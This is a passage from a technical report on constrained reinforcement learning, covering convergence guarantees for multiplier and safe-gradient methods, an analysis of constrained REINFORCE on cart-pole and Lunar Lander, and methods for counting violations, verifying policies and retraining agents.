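The guaranteed improvement is largest at $\alpha=\frac1L(1-e/\lVert\hat g\rVert)$. If the possible error $e$ is as large as the estimate $\hat g$, the learning rate should be zero and the agent should play more episodes before updating. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, so the guaranteed improvement per episode is greatest if the agent waits until $e$ is half the length of $\hat g$ and then uses $\alpha=1/(2L)$.

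With $L=10$, $\sigma^2=50$ and a 5% risk of a larger error, Chebyshev's inequality gives these values:

| Length of the estimated gradient | Episodes for one update | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 400,000 | 0.000125 |

Sharper inequalities would reduce these numbers, but the numbers would still rise steeply as the policy approached a stationary point. The 5% risk applies to each update, so a long run needs a stricter limit per update.

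These rules protect the expected return, not the prescribed probabilities. They can conflict with a prescription, because raising the probability of the prescribed push may reduce the return.

### What multiplier methods guarantee

A method that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier can satisfy its constraints on average while its policy keeps oscillating. In the state where a left push is worth 1 and a right push is worth 3, limiting the probability of a right push to 0.1 requires a multiplier of 2. Both pushes are then equally good, so the gradient doesn't move the policy toward 0.1.

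Many classical proofs therefore cover only a mixture of all the policies from training, like the one Miryoosefi and colleagues use. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that the program then has to store every policy, and they analyse methods with a guarantee for the last policy itself. An entropy bonus gives each multiplier a single best policy. In the example, the best probability of a right push becomes $1/(1+e^{(\lambda-2)/\tau})$ for a multiplier $\lambda$, so with $\tau=0.1$, a probability of exactly 0.1 requires a multiplier of about 2.22. In a test on a constrained problem with two actions, Lu, Lin and colleagues' method converged while a standard multiplier method oscillated.

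Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, penalise large multipliers instead. With a penalty of $\frac{\omega}{2}\lVert\lambda\rVert^2$, the best multiplier equals the remaining violation divided by $\omega$, so a constraint that needs a positive multiplier is always slightly violated. With $\omega=0.01$ and a multiplier of 2, the violation in the example is 0.02, and the agent pushes right with probability 0.12. Using a smaller $\omega$ or training with a stricter limit reduces the violation.

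The theorem of Montenegro and colleagues allows continuous states and several constraints. It assumes that the problem has a saddle point, meaning a policy and multipliers where changing either alone brings no improvement, and that a condition linking gradient and shortfall, like the one above, holds for every multiplier. According to Lu and colleagues, the general version needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-6}$ gradient evaluations for an accuracy of $\epsilon$ and assumes that every direction in weight space changes the policy. The network of Varga and colleagues violates that assumption, because adding the same number to both output biases leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (2024) lowers the number of evaluations to the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$, but covers only a single constraint and makes the same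 assumption.

Lu and colleagues drop this assumption and the common requirement that episodes can start in every state. Their fastest single-loop method needs about $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ gradient evaluations to reach accuracy $\epsilon$, so ten times the accuracy takes about 3,200 times as many evaluations. It covers tabular policies and policies with linear scores, but with linear scores the features must represent the action values very accurately.

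All of these results concern expected costs. A designer can turn an action bound into such a cost, as De Cooman and Suykens do with their visitation densities. But when states are continuous, the probability that the pole passes through exactly 0.25 radians at exactly the listed velocities is normally zero, so the expected cost there is zero whatever the policy does. The designer would have to use a small region instead of a single state, and the limit would then apply to the average probability across that region.

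### Safe gradient steps and probabilistic safety

Another group of methods corrects the gradient instead of learning a Lagrange multiplier. Robust Safe Gradient Flow, the method behind *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, moves the weights in the direction closest to the reward gradient that still preserves the constraint. Its convergence proofs concern points that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. At a KKT point, the policy satisfies every constraint, the constraint gradients balance the reward gradient with nonnegative multipliers, and any constraint with slack has a multiplier of zero.

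*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) proves, under technical conditions, that every bounded path of the continuous-time method approaches the set of KKT points. If these points are isolated, each such path converges to one of them. With suitable finite steps, a run that starts with a permitted policy stays within the permitted policies. Mestres and colleagues identify estimating both the costs and their gradients from episodes as the main practical difficulty. Action bounds are easier in this respect because the network gives each probability and its gradient exactly, so only the reward gradient has to be estimated from samples.

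For a limit on the probability of leaving a safe set, researchers long lacked a usable gradient. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived one:

$$\nabla\Pr(\text{safe})=\mathbb E\Big[G_{\text{safe}}\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\Big]$$

The return $G_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 if the whole episode stays in the safe set and 0 otherwise, and the gradient is estimated with REINFORCE. An unsafe episode adds nothing to the gradient estimate, even if only its last step was unsafe, so the estimate is poor when most episodes are unsafe.

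Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine this gradient with a multiplier. They prove that the policies are safe with the required probability $1-\delta$ on average over a long run. The average return falls short of the best permitted return by at most

$$\frac{\eta(1-\delta)^2}{2}+\epsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is the multiplier's learning rate. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first term is 0.0045. Achieving a small $\epsilon$ is difficult, because after every change of the multiplier the program has to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the global maximum of a non-convex problem. The experiments take one gradient step instead, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The guarantee also applies to the average over policies, not to each policy. If half of them stay safe with probability 0.90 and half with probability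 1, the average is 0.95.

### Where constrained REINFORCE can settle

The following analysis is original to this report and unreviewed. It describes the conditions a policy must meet for the expected update of Varga and colleagues' algorithm to be zero.

With equality constraints, let $\bar g_i$ be the average safe return in constrained state $i$ over all episodes that the current policy could produce. The constrained states and actions are the same in every episode, so only the return varies, and the expected update is zero when

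$$\nabla J(\theta)+\sum_i\bar g_i\,\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i,\theta)=0$$

Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, this is the same as

$$\nabla J(\theta)+\sum_i\mu_i\,\nabla\pi(a_i\mid s_i,\theta)=0,\qquad \mu_i=\frac{\bar g_i}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i,\theta)}$$

This is the first-order condition for maximising $J$ under the constraints, with $\mu_i$ as the multiplier. The constraints also hold. After each episode, the program sets the predicted change in every prescribed probability equal to its distance from the target. If the weights don't change on average, the average predicted change is zero, so the distance must be zero too.

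In the state with values 1 and 3, suppose the designer prescribes a probability of exactly 0.9 for pushing left, and the score gap is again the only weight. Cancelling the drift requires a safe return of −1 after a left push and 27 after a right push. The average is $0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times27=1.8$, and dividing by 0.9 gives a multiplier of 2. This equals the gap between the two values, and it is the same multiplier that a multiplier method has to learn.

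The result requires an unbiased gradient estimate, an invertible matrix and plain gradient steps. It doesn't show that training reaches such a point, or that the point is a maximum. The part of the update that moves the probabilities to their targets is a step of Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated linear approximation. The method converges very fast near a solution but can fail far from one, which is consistent with the quick success from a probability of 0.5 and the overshoot from 0.01. A lower learning rate doesn't make this step smaller, because the safe returns grow enough to offset the change.

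With a single lower bound, the result holds approximately. If the designer requires at least 0.9 and the policy is exactly at that bound, the program gives a safe return of 27 after a right push but 0 instead of −1 after a left push. The average is then 2.7, more than the 1.8 needed for balance, so the policy moves above the bound. It rises slightly with each left push and falls back with most right pushes. At a learning rate of 0.01, the probability averages about 0.901, and the excess shrinks in proportion to the learning rate.

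With several bounds, the result can fail completely, because the quadratic program of Varga and colleagues can violate the KKT conditions by producing a negative safe return for a lower bound or a nonzero safe return for a constraint with slack.

For example, suppose an episode visits states A and B once each. Two numbers describe each state, and their weighted sum is the score gap in favour of pushing right. Each description has length 1. The agent must push right with probability at least 0.9 in A, where pushing left earns 1 more, and at least 0.5 in B. Both probabilities start at 0.5, and the updates use the exact reward gradient in small steps. The inner product of the two descriptions determines how an update in one state affects the other. The last three columns give the probability of pushing right in B:

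| Inner product | Better push in B | Best allowed | Smallest squared returns | Smallest weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Left, by 2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| −0.6 | Right, by 2 | Close to 1 | 0.5 | Close to 1 |

In the first case, pushing right in B helps satisfy the bound in A, so the program keeps adding a positive safe return in B. The policy settles at 0.73 and loses about 0.46 of expected return per episode. In the second case, pushing left in B helps satisfy the bound in A. The program gives the right push in B a safe return of −1, which cancels the reward's incentive to push right, so the policy stays at its lower bound although pushing right is better. The policy loses about 1 per episode, and the multiplier is −2, which violates the KKT conditions. In both cases the constraints hold and the weights have settled, but the policy is not the best one the constraints allow.

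The cart and pole may resemble the second case, because opposite leans require opposite pushes. But if the reward favours the prescribed push in every constrained state, the safe returns can fall to zero and the problem disappears.

The quadratic program can instead minimise the change in the weights. This objective avoids this failure because its safe returns already meet the KKT conditions on multiplier signs and complementary slackness. With exact gradients and small steps, a policy at which the update is zero therefore satisfies all the KKT conditions.

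## Judging a run: published results, checks and signs of failure

No theorem guarantees that constrained REINFORCE finds a good policy, so a designer has to judge the method by its runs. Varga and colleagues tested it on cart-pole and Lunar Lander, training ten agents with different random seeds on each task. Every agent had a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 ReLU neurons.

### The published results

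With the 18 fixed constraints, the cart-pole agents learned the task in about five episodes. Their training loss was large at first because the safe returns were large, but fell once the policy met the constraints. Varga and colleagues then replaced the fixed states with the six sloping regions, constraining one state per region in each episode. These agents learned slightly more slowly, and their loss started higher and took longer to disappear, possibly because the constrained states changed from episode to episode. Their final policy was almost identical to the one learned with fixed constraints.

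These scores would have put the method in the top ten of a public leaderboard for the task, alongside closed-loop controllers. Agents using double deep Q-learning, a standard unconstrained method that learns action values, took much longer to learn.

In Lunar Lander, the agent earns reward for landing near the pad, loses some for burning fuel and more for crashing. It passes if its reward averages 200 over 100 episodes. The constrained agents could land after a few episodes, but after 500 episodes their average was still just below 200, so they didn't pass. Double deep Q-learning took about ten times as long and ended slightly higher. The constrained agents' scores fluctuated less and differed less between seeds, which Varga and colleagues consider an advantage because it helps in deciding when to stop training.

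The constrained agents learned from only every tenth step of their Lunar Lander episodes, which may have contributed to the lower final score.

The paper gives the Lunar Lander network six outputs, although the task has only four actions and the constraints refer only to those four. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, an untrained softmax policy would give about a third of its probability to actions that don't exist, and the program would have to ignore or replace them. Repeating the experiment with four outputs would avoid this problem.

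### What these results leave open

The tenfold difference on Lunar Lander doesn't measure how much the constraints contribute. The constrained agents started with 11 rules that the other agents had to discover, and the two groups also used different learning algorithms. Double deep Q-learning stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, whereas REINFORCE uses each episode once. A fair comparison would run REINFORCE with and without constraints on the same network. Varga and colleagues chose their rules by watching unconstrained landers crash at speed and tip over in mid-air, but they published no learning curve for unconstrained REINFORCE.

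They also didn't compare their method with simple imitation of the prescribed actions. This matters most on the cart and pole, where the constraints nearly amount to a controller. The edges of the six regions lie on two parallel lines, so a single number decides whether a rule applies:

$$u=8\varphi+\dot\varphi$$

Here $\varphi$ is the pole's lean to the right in radians and $\dot\varphi$ is its angular velocity. Within the constrained range, the agent must push left with probability at least 0.95 when $u\le-2$, and right with probability at least 0.95 when $u\ge1.2$. Only the strip between these two lines is left to learn, and a smooth network interpolates across it automatically. If the score gap changed linearly across the strip, the agent would switch from left to right at $u=-0.4$. The rule "push right if $u$ is above −0.4" takes one line of code and no training. Until someone measures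 how well that rule balances the pole, the five-episode result is little evidence about learning from reward.

Ten seeds are also few for judging reliability. Even if all ten runs succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26%.

There is less evidence on safety than on speed. Varga and colleagues report that the policy satisfies the constraints after two or three episodes, but they don't count how often the agents took the wrong action before or after that. If each of the first three episodes included ten visits to a constrained state, and the probability of the right push there was 0.5 in the first episode, 0.86 in the second and 0.93 in the third, the agent would make about seven wrong pushes on average. Their map of the final cart-pole policy covers only states with the cart at rest in the middle of the track, which include only two of the 18 constrained states.

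### Checking a trained policy

The network outputs the probability of each action directly, so checking a bound in one state takes one evaluation of the network and doesn't require running any episodes. The program should check every constrained state after every update and record the largest shortfall, because an average can hide a serious violation. For example, if the probability is 0.04 above its lower bound in 17 states and 0.5 below it in one, the average margin is still positive.

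The designer should then test the policy in states between the constrained ones. The fixed Cartpole set has a gap of 0.5 between neighbouring cart positions, and the cart is at rest in every listed state, so the tests need to vary both position and velocity. A simple method is to draw 10,000 random states from the whole region where the rule should hold. If the policy satisfies the bound in all of them, the designer can be 95% confident that it violates the bound in less than about 0.03% of the region.

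Random states can differ greatly from those the agent meets, so the program should also log the action probabilities along real trajectories wherever the rule applies. For the cart and pole, some test episodes should start with the pole leaning far over or include a knock, because otherwise the log may contain almost no states where the rule applies.

For each episode, the program should keep separate counts of three things:

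- visits at which the policy's probability was below the bound
- wrong actions that the agent took
- failures that the designer wants to prevent, such as a fallen pole

The action counts can differ from the network's probabilities by chance. If the correct push must have a probability of at least 0.95, an agent that visits constrained states 40 times is allowed an average of two wrong pushes. At exactly 0.95, six or more wrong pushes would occur in only about 1.4% of such runs. If that happens regularly while the network's probabilities look correct, the program probably has a fault, such as two actions in the wrong order.

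To find out what the constraints contribute, the designer needs at least four other agents, trained with the same network and seeds:

| Agent for comparison | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE without constraints | The total effect of the designer's rules |
| REINFORCE with a mask | The benefit of teaching the rules to the network instead of applying them at run time |
| REINFORCE with a fixed imitation weight | The benefit of solving for a new return after every episode |
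| REINFORCE with a learned multiplier | The benefit of enforcing the rules without having to visit the constrained states |

Another imitation run is easy to add by setting all the returns from the agent's own episodes to zero and keeping only the safe returns. If the agent trained this way also passes the cart-pole test, the reward wasn't necessary for passing.

Finally, the designer should repeat the tests after changing the environment. A longer pole or a weaker push doesn't alter the trained network, so the action probabilities in any given state stay the same. But the agent will visit different states, and the prescribed action may no longer be right. A faulty sensor can change the action probabilities because it changes the network's input. Suppose the score gap changes linearly between the two constrained leans, as in the earlier illustration, and the sensor reads 0.03 radians too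 low. The probability of pushing right at a lean of 0.25 radians drops from 0.95 to 0.93.

### How recent papers count violations

Several recent papers on safe exploration measure what happens during training as well as how the finished policy behaves. The simplest measure is the total cost an agent incurs while it learns, which As, Sukhija and colleagues report in *ActSafe* (2024, revised 2025). Their algorithm learns a model of the machine, estimates how uncertain that model is, and permits only policies that would respect the cost limit under every plausible version of it. On a simulated pendulum, the agent explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost. Without this restriction, the same algorithm incurred costs but reached a higher reward.

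A running total of wrong actions depends on when the counting starts. The theory in *ActSafe* assumes that the designer can supply some safe policies at the start. The paper's experiments with camera images instead begin with a warm-up period, in which the agent collects 200,000 steps of data without having to be safe. A similar allowance for constrained REINFORCE would leave the first two or three episodes out of the total, and most of the wrong actions are likely to happen in those episodes.

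The timing of violations can also show whether an agent becomes safer during training. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) reports the total number of violations and the point in training by which 90% of them had occurred. On a task where the agent balances a pendulum on a cart, there were 24 violations, 90% of them within the first 7% of training. On a swinging pendulum, there were 4,211, and the 90% point came after 82% of training. If violations had occurred at a constant rate, it would have come after 90%, so the agent hardly became safer over time.

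Majumdar and colleagues also calculate a lower limit on the probability that the learned policy stays safe. They use a barrier function $B(s)$, which is at most $\eta$ in the starting state and at least $\nu$ in every unsafe state. If its expected value rises by at most $c$ per step, then over $T$ steps

$$\Pr(\text{the agent reaches an unsafe state})\le\frac{\eta+cT}{\nu}$$

For example, with $\eta=0.02$, $c=0.0001$, $\nu=1$ and 200 steps, the probability is at most 0.04. Because the algorithm estimates $c$ from data, this limit holds only with a certain confidence. The guaranteed probability of staying safe was 0.972 for the pendulum on the cart but only 0.643 for the swinging pendulum. Majumdar and colleagues give no violation counts for the comparison algorithms, so their training figures don't show that their algorithm caused fewer violations.

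Tests of the finished policies show why a violation count should be reported with the reward. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, one algorithm with a learned multiplier had a cost of 0 and a reward of about 0, so its policy was safe but useless for the task. Another had a cost of 12 and a reward of 93.

Lim and colleagues dealt with this by comparing agents that performed equally well. They measured the agents every 100 episodes during training, grouped the results by return, and compared the average largest pole angle within each group. One of the other algorithms had small pole angles in several settings but also poor returns, which a comparison of angles alone would not have shown. The same method would suit a comparison of constrained and unconstrained REINFORCE, because the constrained agent usually reaches a given score much earlier.

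### What formal verification adds

Testing 10,000 states can't prove that a policy satisfies a bound throughout a region, because a violation may lie between the samples. Formal verification can prove that the bound holds for every state in the region, or find a state where it fails. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes two main approaches. The first expresses the network and a violation of the bound as logical constraints, then uses a solver to search for a counterexample. The second propagates ranges of values through the network, layer by layer, and checks whether every possible output satisfies the bound.

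A tiny network shows how the second approach works. It has one input $x$ between 1 and 2 and two hidden neurons with values $3x$ and $2x$. The score gap in favour of pushing right is twice the first neuron's value minus the second's. The rule requires this gap to be at least 2.94, which corresponds to a 0.95 probability of pushing right.

| Range of $x$ | First neuron | Second neuron | Calculated minimum gap | True minimum gap |
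|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 3 to 6 | 2 to 4 | $2\times3-4=2$ | 4 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 3 to 4.5 | 2 to 3 | $2\times3-3=3$ | 4 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 4 | $2\times4.5-4=5$ | 6 |

The true gap is $4x$, so the policy satisfies the rule everywhere. The verifier can't confirm this on the full range because it combines the smallest value of the first neuron with the largest value of the second, although the two can't occur at once. After it splits the range in half, the calculated minimum on each half exceeds 2.94, which completes the proof.

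Bounds on action probabilities fit this method well. With two actions, the verifier can check the gap between their scores and ignore the softmax. With four actions, the prescribed action has a probability of at least 0.95 if its score exceeds each of the other three by at least 4.04. That condition is slightly stricter than necessary, so a policy can fail it and still satisfy the bound.

Marzari and colleagues note that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard and that splitting the input region can require an exponential number of checks. If the verifier halves the range of every continuous input three times, it has 4,096 boxes to check for the cart and pole and more than a million for Lunar Lander. Good verifiers split only where they need to, but a wide network and a large region can still require more checks than they can complete.

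A proof about action probabilities also does not establish whether the pole will fall. The designer's rule concerns one decision at a time, so a verifier can check it without a model of the cart. To check whether the agent ever reaches an unsafe state, the verifier has to follow the policy and the cart together over many steps, and the ranges it computes become looser as the number of steps grows. A softmax policy can always choose the wrong push, so there is nearly always some possible sequence of pushes that drops the pole, and a verifier can usually show at most that such sequences are unlikely.

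### Retraining where the agent broke the rule

Once the designer knows where an agent misbehaves, the agent can practise there. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Donti and colleagues, 2025) automates this. Whenever the agent violates a behavioural preference, such as "avoid collisions", the program takes the state just before the violation and creates a retrain area by putting a small interval around each number in that state. If a similar area already exists, the program merges the two.

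Each new episode begins in a randomly chosen retrain area with probability $\epsilon$ and in an ordinary starting state otherwise. The value of $\epsilon$ falls during training, so the agent doesn't spend the whole run on its past mistakes. The method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. It also assumes that states close to a violation are dangerous. For a power grid, where this may not be true, Marzari and colleagues used the exact states without intervals.

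They added the method to PPO and to TRPO, a related algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Both versions used a Lagrange multiplier on the cost. Over 50 runs per method, the average share of training steps in which the agents violated their constraint was:

| Method | Hopping robot | Running robot | Power grid | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
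| PPO with retraining | 0.04 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| TRPO | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| TRPO with retraining | 0.25 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Retraining reduced violations greatly for the two robots and slightly in navigation, but increased them in the power grid. By the end of training, all the methods respected their limits, and the robots earned higher rewards without retraining.

Marzari and colleagues then used a formal verifier to measure the portion of each of three retrain areas in which the navigation policies would move fast enough to collide. With PPO and a multiplier, retraining lowered the average portion from 0.013% to 0.006% in the first area, from 0.05% to 0% in the second and from 0.1% to 0.012% in the third. They also verified versions without a multiplier. Retraining gave the lower figure in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and both exceptions involved TRPO. The test is somewhat biased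 towards retraining, because all three areas came from runs that used retraining. The percentages are also calculated as if every state in an area were equally likely, so they are not collision rates for a robot in use.

Constrained REINFORCE doesn't need extra visits to the states where a bound applies in order to enforce it, but those visits would still be useful because they show what happens after the prescribed action. An agent that never starts with a leaning pole gets little evidence about whether pushing right is a good response to the lean.

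### Signs of failure

A program that logs the score, the largest shortfall and the individual safe returns after every episode gives the designer enough to recognise the most common problems:

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe returns stay large and some bounds remain violated | Constraints conflict | Look for large returns of opposite sign in similar states, then add slack or remove a rule |
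| Safe returns stay large but the bounds hold | The reward opposes the prescribed action | Test whether the prescription is right |
| Probabilities swing from one side of their target to the other | Update steps are too large | Limit the change in the score gap per episode |
| The bounds hold but the score levels off below that of an unconstrained agent | A prescription is wrong | Remove constraints one at a time and retrain |
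| The bounds hold at grid points but not between them | Constraints are too sparse | Add the worst state found between them |
| The bounds hold everywhere but the agent still fails | The rules don't cover the real danger | Trace failures back to the last state from which the agent could have recovered |

The first two signs are easy to confuse if the program logs only the total loss. When constraints conflict, the policy stays far from at least one target despite the large safe returns. If the reward opposes a prescription instead, the safe return does bring the policy close to its target, but the program has to supply a new safe return after every episode.

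When probabilities oscillate, lowering the learning rate may not be enough, because the safe returns grow to offset it. If the predicted and actual changes in the constrained states differ widely, the safe returns are probably the problem.

A designer who suspects that a prescribed action is wrong can test it in a simulator. The agent starts many episodes in the constrained state, half with the prescribed action and half with the alternative, and then follows its normal policy. If returns have a standard deviation of 50 and the true difference is 20, about 100 episodes for each action give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. In the fixed Cartpole states, the pole leans past the angle at which an episode normally ends, so this test would need a smaller lean or a wider limit. The result also depends on the current policy, because an agent that has hardly ever taken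 the alternative action may act badly after it. The designer should therefore let the agent train on episodes that start with that action before trusting the comparison.
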